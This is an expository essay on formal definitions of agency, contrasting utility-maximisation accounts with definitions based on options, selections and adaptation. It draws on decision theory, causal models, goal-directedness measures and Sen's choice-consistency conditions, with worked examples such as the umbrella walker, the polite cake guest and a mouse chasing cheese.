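# Defining agents by their choices instead of by what they optimise

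## What is an agent usually taken to be, and what would a different definition use?

An agent is something that acts, such as a person crossing a road, a firm setting a price, or perhaps a bacterium swimming towards food. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists all use the word, but they apply it to different things. In the widest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change in something else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that such agents are virtually everywhere. Philosophers more often mean something that can act intentionally. On their standard theory, which grew out of work by Donald Davidson in the 1960s, an event is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. This theory fits adult humans well enough, but it fits simple organisms badly because they seem to act without having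 beliefs. It is also hard to apply to machines, since people disagree about whether machines have beliefs.

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that even the leading AI companies emphasise different things. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. The Alignment Forum's *Agent*, a reference page for researchers trying to give AI systems the goals people intend, gives two definitions. The loose one, from a well-known AI textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, including an automatic door. The strict one, which most formal work starts from, describes a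 "rational agent" that has a utility function, forms beliefs about its surroundings, and takes the action that maximises its utility.

### The standard picture

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a current statement of it. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation, which carries partial information about the state, and then takes an action; the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The agent's beliefs are probabilities over the hidden states, and it revises them by Bayes's rule as observations come in. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that says what a system does given what it has observed so far. A *utility function*, written u, assigns a number to every complete course of events τ, higher for those the agent prefers. The agent then follows the policy

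$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)]$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the probability that the agent assigns to each course of events if it follows π. In words: for every available policy, work out how good things would be on average, and take a policy with the highest average.

With a single decision the formula shrinks to something one can do by hand. The *expected utility* of an act A is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given the act:

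$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies expected utility to a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and free if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If the same three outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, their ranking would be unchanged, but taking the umbrella would have expected utility 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, never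 changes which act has the higher expected utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions ranks those gambles exactly as if by expected utility, which is part of this picture's appeal. The picture is easily turned into an *optimisation-based definition*, on which something is an agent because it maximises some objective, or because "maximiser" is the best description of it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it pursues some goal with how well it fits a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and compute from this the probability that the system is an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) goes further and makes reliably performing the action with the highest expected utility a necessary condition of agency.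 The main rival picture, from neuroscience, treats an agent as working to make its observations match a preferred pattern. Even on that picture the agent minimises a quantity, and Levine shows that the preferred pattern can be rewritten as a utility function.

Definitions based on optimisation have known problems. For example, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything counts as a maximiser under a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. The alternative is to leave out the objective and define an agent by its choices. Whether that can work depends on what one has to start from and what one means by a choice.

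### Looking for an agent where nothing has a label

Decision theory is normally used to work out which act an agent should perform, given a set of possible acts. The umbrella problem, for example, starts with a walker and two acts. An explanation of what makes something an agent can't start this way, because it would assume what it is meant to explain.

The harder task begins with a *world model*, a description of the possible states or histories of the world and how they depend on one another. An agent may carry such a model in its head, and that is how Levine uses the term. In the search for a definition, though, the model belongs to the theorist, and the agent, if there is one, is somewhere inside it. The research wiki page *Defining agents* states the goal as a formal criterion that would settle whether a given system has an agent in it, and if so, where. (The page also suggests detecting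 optimisation as a first step, on the grounds that successful agents are optimisers, so the standard picture is never far away.)

If the laws of physics are the same everywhere and determine everything that happens, they apply equally to a volume of space that contains a human and to one that does not, yet the two volumes plainly differ. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) studies this difference in artificial universes that are simpler than real physics, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all switch on and off by the same rule. Certain patterns hold together in it, such as the glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. The rule is not defined in terms of gliders, so anyone who wants to call such a pattern an agent has to specify which cells at which times belong to it, which changes count as its actions, and what it perceives. This is difficult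 because when two gliders collide and a glider comes out, for example, many existing methods cannot determine whether it is one of the original two. The thesis proposes definitions of entities, actions and perceptions for universes of this kind, and leaves the pursuit of goals for later work.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a related point by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can think of the game as a function from button presses to pictures, so it is clear what his alternatives are. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means for her to choose it over the others. The standard picture of an agent describes Alexei, but a definition that has to work inside a world model must deal with agents like Emmy.

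One common format for a world model is the *structural causal model*, which consists of a set of variables and an equation for each that specifies how it depends on others and, in general, on random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, three variables remain: the knob setting, the flame and how well done the meat gets, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The equations are Flame = Knob and Meat = Flame. With the knob at 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside the model by replacing its equation and leaving the others alone. Setting Flame = 1 makes the meat come out rare while the knob stays at 3, whereas merely seeing a low flame would be evidence that somebody had turned the knob down. An intervention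 can also replace an equation with a new rule instead of a fixed value. For example, the grill could be rebuilt so that Flame = 4 − Knob, and then setting 1 would give the highest flame and setting 3 the lowest.

A modeller who already knows where the agents are can mark them by using a causal game, which is a structural causal model with players added. The decision variables in a causal game have no equations, and the players are free to supply them. In a plain structural causal model, every variable has an equation or a value set from outside, including the cook's hand on the knob, so nothing marks the hand, rather than the flame, as an agent.

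### Three things "choice" can mean

To find the cook by looking for choices, one has to know what to look for, and the word covers at least three things.

A choice may be a matter of *options*, meaning the things an agent could do. The walker has two, umbrella or no umbrella, whichever one she takes and whatever her reasons. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) takes this sense as basic. It observes that decision theorists have mostly studied how to evaluate acts, and it studies the acts themselves, starting from an agent that can freely choose among several. It quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for whom an act is a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The approach, like Jeffrey's phrase, has the advantage of not mentioning utility, but it leaves "could" unexplained and already assumes an agent.

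An agent's *selections* are what it picks from each set of alternatives it is offered. If the walker is offered an umbrella or nothing, she takes the umbrella. If a raincoat is also on offer, she takes that instead. A *choice function* gives the alternatives chosen from every such set, or menu. It contains no utilities, and there may or may not be a ranking behind the choices. Someone must already have settled what the options are. Most menus will never be offered, so the complete function describes a *disposition*, meaning how a system would behave in circumstances that may never occur.

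The third sense is *adaptation*, a change in a system's policy in response to a change in what its actions would bring about. A cook and a brick wedged against a grill's knob can both hold it at 3. If the grill is rebuilt so that the knob works backwards, and the cook is told, a cook who still wants well-done meat will turn the knob to 1, while the brick will stay where it is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions affected the world differently, which includes the cook but not the brick. The paper presents it as an advantage that the definition doesn't require knowing beforehand who the decision-makers are or what they are optimising. Other work has adopted the definition, including *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which calls it "functional agency".

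A system can choose in one of these senses but not in another. A vending machine that gives the same drink for the same button selects in a perfectly regular pattern but does not adapt. A person in a room with two unlocked doors has two options even if she has never picked between doors before and never will again. The senses also require different evidence. Options have to be identified from the structure of the model, selections from behaviour across many menus, and adaptation from experiments that alter the consequences of acting.

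Each of the main proposals for defining agents by choice builds on selections, options or adaptation. The theory of choice functions, from economics, is about selections. Cartesian frames are about options, and so is the logic of "seeing to it that", in which philosophers analyse acting as making sure of something while several futures are still open. Kenton and colleagues' causal test is about adaptation. Work on bare physical models, such as Biehl's, must first find the entities that might have options.

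### Four test cases

Four cases are useful for telling the proposals apart, because intuitions about them are either very firm or badly divided.

The first example, from Kenton and colleagues, is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the goal were to reduce the flow of water, no rock could do better, yet it achieves this by accident and hardly anyone would call it an agent. It is a more awkward case than the falling stone that Orseau and colleagues discuss. Newton's laws predict the stone's curved path directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained. Kenton and colleagues rule out the rock in the pipe because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

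A thermostat switches on the heating when the room is colder than its setting. Orseau and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, consider it a borderline case because it can be described about equally simply as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the room close to the set temperature"). Levine suggests testing this by connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It would then respond to a cold room by cooling it further. But an engineer who knew about the new wiring would have built it differently, so whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends largely on whether the engineer is considered part of the system.

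The third case is a trained program whose policy no longer changes, such as the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves. Orseau and colleagues describe this network as playing at a high level even without searching future positions. A mechanical account of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. But because training has finished, the network would keep playing the same moves even if the rules changed so that those moves lost. Here too, one could count the training process as part of the system, which for Kenton and colleagues changes whether it qualifies as an agent.

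Current AI agents make the third case harder. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, is a fixed function while it runs. Yet systems built on one devise new courses of action as they run, using a goal stated in ordinary language, their observations and their memory. These facts are compatible because a policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. If the observations include a message that the knob now works backwards, the same rule can prescribe 3 before the message and 1 after it. Whether that counts as adaptation depends on whether one looks at the rule or the behaviour it produces.

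The last case is a person who chooses inconsistently, as nearly everyone does. In the experiment behind *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, participants played the same game twice and did not always make the same choice the second time. This happened whether they had equal or unequal information about the alternatives, and more often when the game was longer. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a study by Duersch and colleagues in which 85% of participants kept consistent attitudes to risk over two months, but only 57% did so for ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. People who choose this way may not fit any single utility function. Yet humans are perhaps the most typical agents, as Kenton and colleagues say, so a definition that excludes such people is flawed.

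## Why not define an agent as whatever maximises a utility function?

The trouble with this definition is that everything satisfies it. Take any policy π, however pointless, and give utility 1 to every history in which each action is one that π prescribes, and 0 to every other history:

$$u_\pi(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } \tau \text{ conforms to } \pi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

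A system that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no policy can do better, so π maximises expected utility. For example, a brick wedged against the knob of a grill has the policy of holding the knob at 3 whatever happens. If histories in which the knob stays at 3 have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the brick maximises expected utility. A thermostat with crossed wires that heats a room when it is hot also maximises some utility function, as does a person who pays a penny at each step to trade the same goods round in a circle.

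Every policy maximises a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that treating something as an agent with such a function makes no false predictions, but only because it makes no substantial ones. The function u_π fits one policy exactly, but nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this observation against a common argument that advanced AI would tend to pursue goals. The argument relies on coherence theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* puts Shah's reply in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function does not show that a system has goals. The comment accepts this reasoning but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and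 goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. Levine describes one way such a force could work: a trader with circular preferences ends up poorer, so competition may favour systems that look like maximisers. If that is right, it is a reason to expect such systems to be common, but it does not help to define them, because u_π is still a utility function like any other.

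Restricting what the utility may depend on excludes some things, but it doesn't exclude a brick. Suppose the utility must depend on how well done the meat is and on nothing else. Then something that sets the knob at random, using all four positions, no longer maximises any allowed utility, since it would do better to stick to the position that gives the best meat. But the brick at 3 is still optimal for anyone who likes meat well done, and a brick at 1 is optimal for anyone who likes it rare. Somebody also has to decide that the utility should depend on the meat and not on the knob, because the formula doesn't specify this.

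### What behaviour leaves open

Watching a system, for however long, is not enough to find its real utility function without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this. The paper is concerned with people, who depart from ideal rationality in systematic ways. An observer therefore has to infer both a reward function R, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

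Take a person who drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. At least three pairs are compatible with this policy:

| Reading | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for coffee in the morning and for tea in the evening, 0 for the reverse | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for coffee in the morning and for tea in the evening, 0 for the reverse | Take the action with the lowest reward |
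| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Drink coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the rewards |

More observation would not help to choose between them, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Any other reward function is also compatible with the policy if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy.

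Preferring the simplest explanation barely helps us choose among the three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they show that all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying the planner to the reward function in the simplest compatible pair yields π. A few more lines of code can then build any of the three pairs from π, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes little code, so a sensible account of the coffee drinker is hardly simpler than its mirror image, in which the drinker has the opposite desires and systematically defeats them.

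The account that most people would consider right is probably longer than these, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full planner would have to specify by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right account is longer, and they give arguments for this but no proof. Their other results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. They reply that a reasonable language would not be like that.

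This kind of ambiguity would hardly matter in physics, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. Preferences are different because other people may want to act on them. A friend who brings the coffee drinker a cup every morning helps them on the rational reading, harms them on the anti-rational reading, and makes no difference on the indifferent one. Yet people judge each other's wants all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation, and call these normative assumptions.

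The indifferent reading describes the coffee drinker as a device that runs through a fixed routine, and it fits the behaviour exactly as well as the reading that describes the drinker as a perfect agent. This matters for the definition of an agent because it means we cannot tell from something's behaviour whether it is a maximiser.

### Making the goal earn its place

Someone who wants to keep the objective can accept all this and add a condition: a system is an agent only if describing it in terms of a goal is useful. The best-known version is Dennett's *intentional stance*. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs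 or chips, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, one can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if doing so would lose its rook.

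For Dennett, something is an intentional system if this strategy predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". Whether the strategy succeeds is an objective matter. Dennett compares it with astrology. If horoscopes did predict some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none. The intentional stance could fail in the same way, so the definition is not empty. The definition also deals with the coffee drinker, but only by assumption. Dennett's method starts from perfect rationality and from desires a creature ought to have, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain, and makes allowances afterwards, so the anti-rational reading is never a serious candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann would call these starting points normative assumptions.

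The strategy also works in some surprising places. Dennett advises people in areas with late spring storms to plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Because the stance is somewhat useful almost everywhere, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people who discuss AI safety stop asking whether a system is an agent and instead ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, which requires a measure.

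Orseau and colleagues provide one by making goals compete with mechanical descriptions:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the system's actions, given its observations, if the system is one of a range of goal-seeking agents. $M_d$ is the same probability if the system is one of a range of devices. The two hypotheses start out equally likely.

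The researchers tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it, with occasional deviations. There are 24 such combinations and more than 10¹⁴ possible tables. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. The researchers moved the triangle along various paths and calculated how badly each hypothesis explained them. The numbers below are negative logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better.

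| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

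Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds that the circling triangle is a device are therefore over 200 million to one, while the straight path favours an agent by about 900 to one. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it favours an agent even more strongly, by about 100,000 to one, because the difficulty of reaching that balloon outweighed the wasted steps. So the method can recognise clumsy agents, which is an advantage if the definition is meant to include people.

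The fifth path shows that the result depends heavily on which hypotheses are considered. Its figure of 30.3 comes from a model in which agents occasionally change their goals. If agents' goals were fixed in the model, the figure would have been 92.1, and the path would have looked like a device's.

u_π was not a problem in these experiments because there were only four goals to choose from. Orseau and colleagues also sketch a general version that admits every computable goal but gives less weight to goals that take longer to describe. Describing u_π takes about as long as describing π itself, so using it has no advantage over a mechanical description. But if only length counts, a device's description can include an all-purpose program for pursuing goals, so the agent's description can never be shorter by more than the length of that program. If computing time counts as well, devices are penalised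 for the time they spend planning and agents are not, and then everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose penalising agents too, for example by counting the length of each goal twice, but then which systems count as agents depends on the size of the penalty. They call the resulting probability subjective in any case, since it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

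Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach, which they describe as compressing a system's behaviour with the help of an objective. The first concerns very small policies. If a system does nothing but set one switch to on or off, its policy already has a very short description, and mentioning a goal cannot make it shorter. One can check this in Orseau and colleagues' formulas. Suppose that the situation never changes and that one position of the switch is best for the goal. For any sequence of T settings of which k are the best one, both hypotheses give the probability

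$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

The probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at exactly one half, however long anyone watches and whatever the system does.

The other objection is that the method relies only on what a system actually does, so it can make an accident look like a purpose. For example, we can't tell from the behaviour of the rock in the pipe that it would have stayed the same in a wider pipe.

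### Measuring goals against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett, but they compare the goal with pure chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a causal model in which somebody has picked out one or more variables as possible decisions. It also needs a candidate utility function U. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, one finds the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. The resulting set of policies, $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$, represents pursuers of the goal at every level of skill. The score is the extent to which the best-fitting member of the set predicts the actual policy π better than a uniform guess does:

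$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{D} \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|} \right) \right]$$

$D$ ranges over the decisions, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes the decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of possible actions.

The worked example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. For a single decision, the policies in the set choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where β stands for skill. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives a weight of 2 to running towards the cheese and ½ to running away, and so predicts the mouse's 0.8 probability of running towards it. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 log 0.8 +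 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that picks a direction at random scores 0.

Both trivial utility functions now fail. If utility is constant, the most random policy is the uniform one, which predicts no better than chance, so every system scores 0. The function u_π depends on the system's own actions, so it can be excluded by measuring goals only with respect to other variables. This is essential because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that it would therefore be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

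They also tested the measure in a small simulated world, where an agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. An optimal agent's score also fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that anything is trying to succeed. But the score stayed high when they used the best-fitting utility function instead. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

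The measure still has trouble with the harder cases. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, the same as the perfect cheese-seeker, so the problem of anti-rational readings recurs. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score. Small policies are no longer a problem, though a single choice between two actions can never score more than 0.69. The rock is still a problem. If a modeller treats its size as a decision with two possible values, fitting the pipe or not, and the flow of water as the utility, a rock that always fits also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions where the system operates. They suggest that one might separate true goals from spurious ones by changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do.

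*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too strong, because once the variables and the permitted utility functions are fixed, the mouse's score is a definite number that anyone can check. But the modeller chooses the variables, and that choice can change the result. A system pursuing a goal that involves a variable the modeller left out will get a misleadingly low score.

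### Active inference

The rival picture from neuroscience, *active inference*, also seems to avoid utility functions. Levine sets out the details. In place of a utility function, the agent has a goal distribution g, which assigns a probability to each observation, higher for those the agent would like to make. It prefers policies with a low *expected free energy*:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

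In the first term, $-\log g(x_t)$ is the surprise of observation $x_t$ under the goal $g$. If $g$ gives a normal body temperature a probability of 0.99 and a low one 0.01, the normal temperature has a surprise of 0.01 and the low one 4.6, so a creature with this goal puts on a coat to stay warm. The second term is the information the agent expects its observations to provide about the hidden state $z_t$ of the world.

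Minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected utility if the utility of a history is defined as the sum of log g over its observations. Because of the information term, an active-inference agent values information directly, whereas a utility maximiser values it only for what it can do with it. A constant utility function therefore makes every policy optimal, but a flat goal distribution does not, because the active-inference agent still prefers policies that teach it more. The agent is still defined by an objective, though a different one from expected utility.

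### The case for keeping utility

There are nevertheless good reasons to include utility in a definition of agency. A reward function is usually much shorter than a policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, and it carries over better to new environments. Someone who knows that a cook wants well-done meat can predict what the cook will do with a rebuilt grill, but a list of the cook's past knob settings wouldn't help. Goals also matter for safety because, in Levine's example, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb.

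The fullest defence is in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, which requires more of an agent than maximising expected utility. An agent must also be able to build a model of the world and use it to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions. It must be able to maximise expected utility, but may sometimes fail to do so. This definition is meant to capture what people do when they deliberate, such as when deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. The paper does not present it as the only correct notion of agency, and leaves aside looser uses of the word, under which a thermostat or even a traumatic memory can be an agent.

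Defining agents by their choices has support from several fields. Philosophers who disagree about free will, such as Harry Frankfurt and Robert Kane, still tend to treat representing and assessing possible actions as central to agency. In psychology, Kulakova and colleagues found that people's sense of agency is strongest when they have alternative actions with different outcomes. Neuroscientists have linked the same feeling to a part of the brain that helps select among competing actions.

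AI theory provides a more formal argument. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent which does well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Levine explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments, where a hidden factor determines which one works. An experimenter gradually raises the probability of this factor, telling the agent the probability each time, until the agent switches treatments. If the agent is choosing optimally, the two treatments must have equal expected utility at that point, which reveals how effective the agent believes each one to be. This inference works only because the experimenter already knows the agent's utility function. The notion of utility is therefore useful here, since behaviour alone determines neither an agent's goal nor its beliefs, but it reveals the beliefs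 once the goal is known.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* also considers whether a system could do without a model by looking up the right action in a stored table. In a complex environment the table would be impossibly large, because it would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals. A realistic system must instead represent how these factors affect the value of each action, for example that rain makes walking worse.

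Most of this evidence supports the requirements that agents model the world and compare alternatives. There is less support for maximising. People in Kulakova and colleagues' research felt more like agents when their alternatives led to different outcomes, but this does not show that they chose the best alternative. The expected utility formula also needs a ready-made list of actions, as it did for the walker with the umbrella. The other methods need something similar. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, and MacDermott and colleagues need somebody to specify which variables might be decisions.

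## Can choices identify an agent when no preference ordering explains them?

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumers without "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", using only what they buy at which prices. His approach became known as *revealed preference*. Kenneth Arrow later simplified it by considering choices from every finite set of alternatives, including sets that no shopper will ever face. This suggests defining an agent as anything whose choices follow the right pattern, whatever it is trying to achieve, but that pattern is difficult to find.

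### When choices fit a ranking

A *choice function* C takes each menu S, which is a finite, non-empty set of alternatives, and returns C(S), a non-empty part of that menu. If C(S) contains one alternative, the chooser takes it. If it contains two, the chooser would accept either. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen studied two conditions that connect choices from different menus. *Contraction consistency*, or α, requires that whatever the chooser picks from a menu, it also picks from any smaller menu that still contains it:

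$$x \in C(S) \text{ and } x \in T \subseteq S \;\Rightarrow\; x \in C(T)$$

*Expansion consistency*, or β, concerns ties. If the chooser would accept either x or y from a menu, then on any larger menu it must accept both or neither:

$$x, y \in C(T) \text{ and } T \subseteq S \;\Rightarrow\; \big(x \in C(S) \Leftrightarrow y \in C(S)\big)$$

Sen illustrated α and β with sport. α requires that a world champion from Pakistan also be a champion of Pakistan. β requires that if one champion of Pakistan is a world champion, then all champions of Pakistan are world champions.

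A choice function satisfies α and β if and only if some ranking of the alternatives, possibly with ties, puts exactly the chosen ones at the top of every menu. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, notes that finding the ranking takes an exhaustive search of all choice situations, but the proof that it exists is short. Call x at least as good as y if the chooser would accept x from the menu {x, y}. By α, anything the chooser accepts from a larger menu is at least as good as everything else on it. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything on a menu S, and let z be something the chooser accepts from S. By α, the chooser also accepts z from {x, z}. It accepts x from that pair as well, so by β it accepts x from S.

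The relation is also transitive. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z. The chooser must accept something from {x, y, z}. If it accepts z, then by the same reasoning it accepts y, and if it accepts y, it accepts x. So it accepts x in any case, and by α it accepts x from {x, z}.

If there are finitely many alternatives, anyone can number the ranks, and the numbers are a utility function. A definition that requires α and β is therefore an optimisation-based definition after all, although the optimisation is now a conclusion instead of a premise. (Only the order of these numbers means anything. Expected utility needs further conditions on choices among gambles.)

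Some things that hardly anyone would call agents also satisfy α and β. Rainwater on a hillside runs down the lowest open channel, and if someone blocks that channel, it takes the next lowest. If we treat the open channels as a menu, the water satisfies both conditions, with a ranking by height. So α and β are not sufficient for agency, and they are not necessary either, because people who violate them are still agents.

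### The polite guest

In an example from Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, a guest wants as much cake as possible but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. The guest therefore always takes the second largest:

| Slices on the plate | Slice taken |
|---|---|
| Small, medium | Small |
| Small, large | Small |
| Medium, large | Medium |
| Small, medium, large | Medium |

The guest takes the medium slice when all three are available but takes the small one when only the small and medium slices remain, which violates α. There are never any ties, so β holds trivially. Someone who saw only the choices between two slices would conclude that the guest likes small slices best. Gray describes a similar case at a party, where a bowl holds two mangos and two apples. Gray asks for a mango, but then an economist takes the other mango. Gray, who would now be taking the last one, asks for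 an apple instead.

Besides manners, information conveyed by the menu can lead someone to violate α. In an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frogs' legs, because a kitchen that can prepare frogs' legs can probably cook a good steak.

Describing the slices more fully lets a ranking fit the guest's choices again, but the same method works for any behaviour. Taking a medium slice while a larger one is on the plate is polite, whereas taking the largest slice, which happens to be medium, is not. If these count as different alternatives, α does not require the guest to treat them alike. But if every alternative's description includes the menu it is on, no alternative appears on two menus. α and β only constrain choices across menus that share alternatives,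 so even a chooser who picks at random then satisfies them.

A theorist can limit redescription by allowing only some differences between alternatives to count. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The last preference may come from a fear of being a coward, since staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson proposes treating two alternatives as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. On this view, people may care about cowardice but not about the mere fact that mountaineering was available. This keeps α from becoming empty, but the theorist now needs a view about what people may reasonably care about, which a record of choices doesn't provide.

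Sen concluded more generally that the idea of choices being consistent or inconsistent by themselves is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell which they are without referring to objectives, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other, but taking a medium slice on one occasion and a small one on another is a contradiction only given some idea of what the guest is doing. The choices in the table are a mistake if the guest just wants cake, but if the guest also wants to be polite, the mistake would be to take the medium slice from the smaller plate.

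Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, answer that the standard theory can include norms. They let a norm rule out some alternatives on each menu, then look for a ranking that explains the choice among the rest. This works for the guest, because the norm rules out the largest slice and the guest always takes the largest of the rest. But the norm must be established independently of the choices it helps explain. Otherwise, a theorist could explain any choice function by inventing a norm that forbids everything except what the chooser took.

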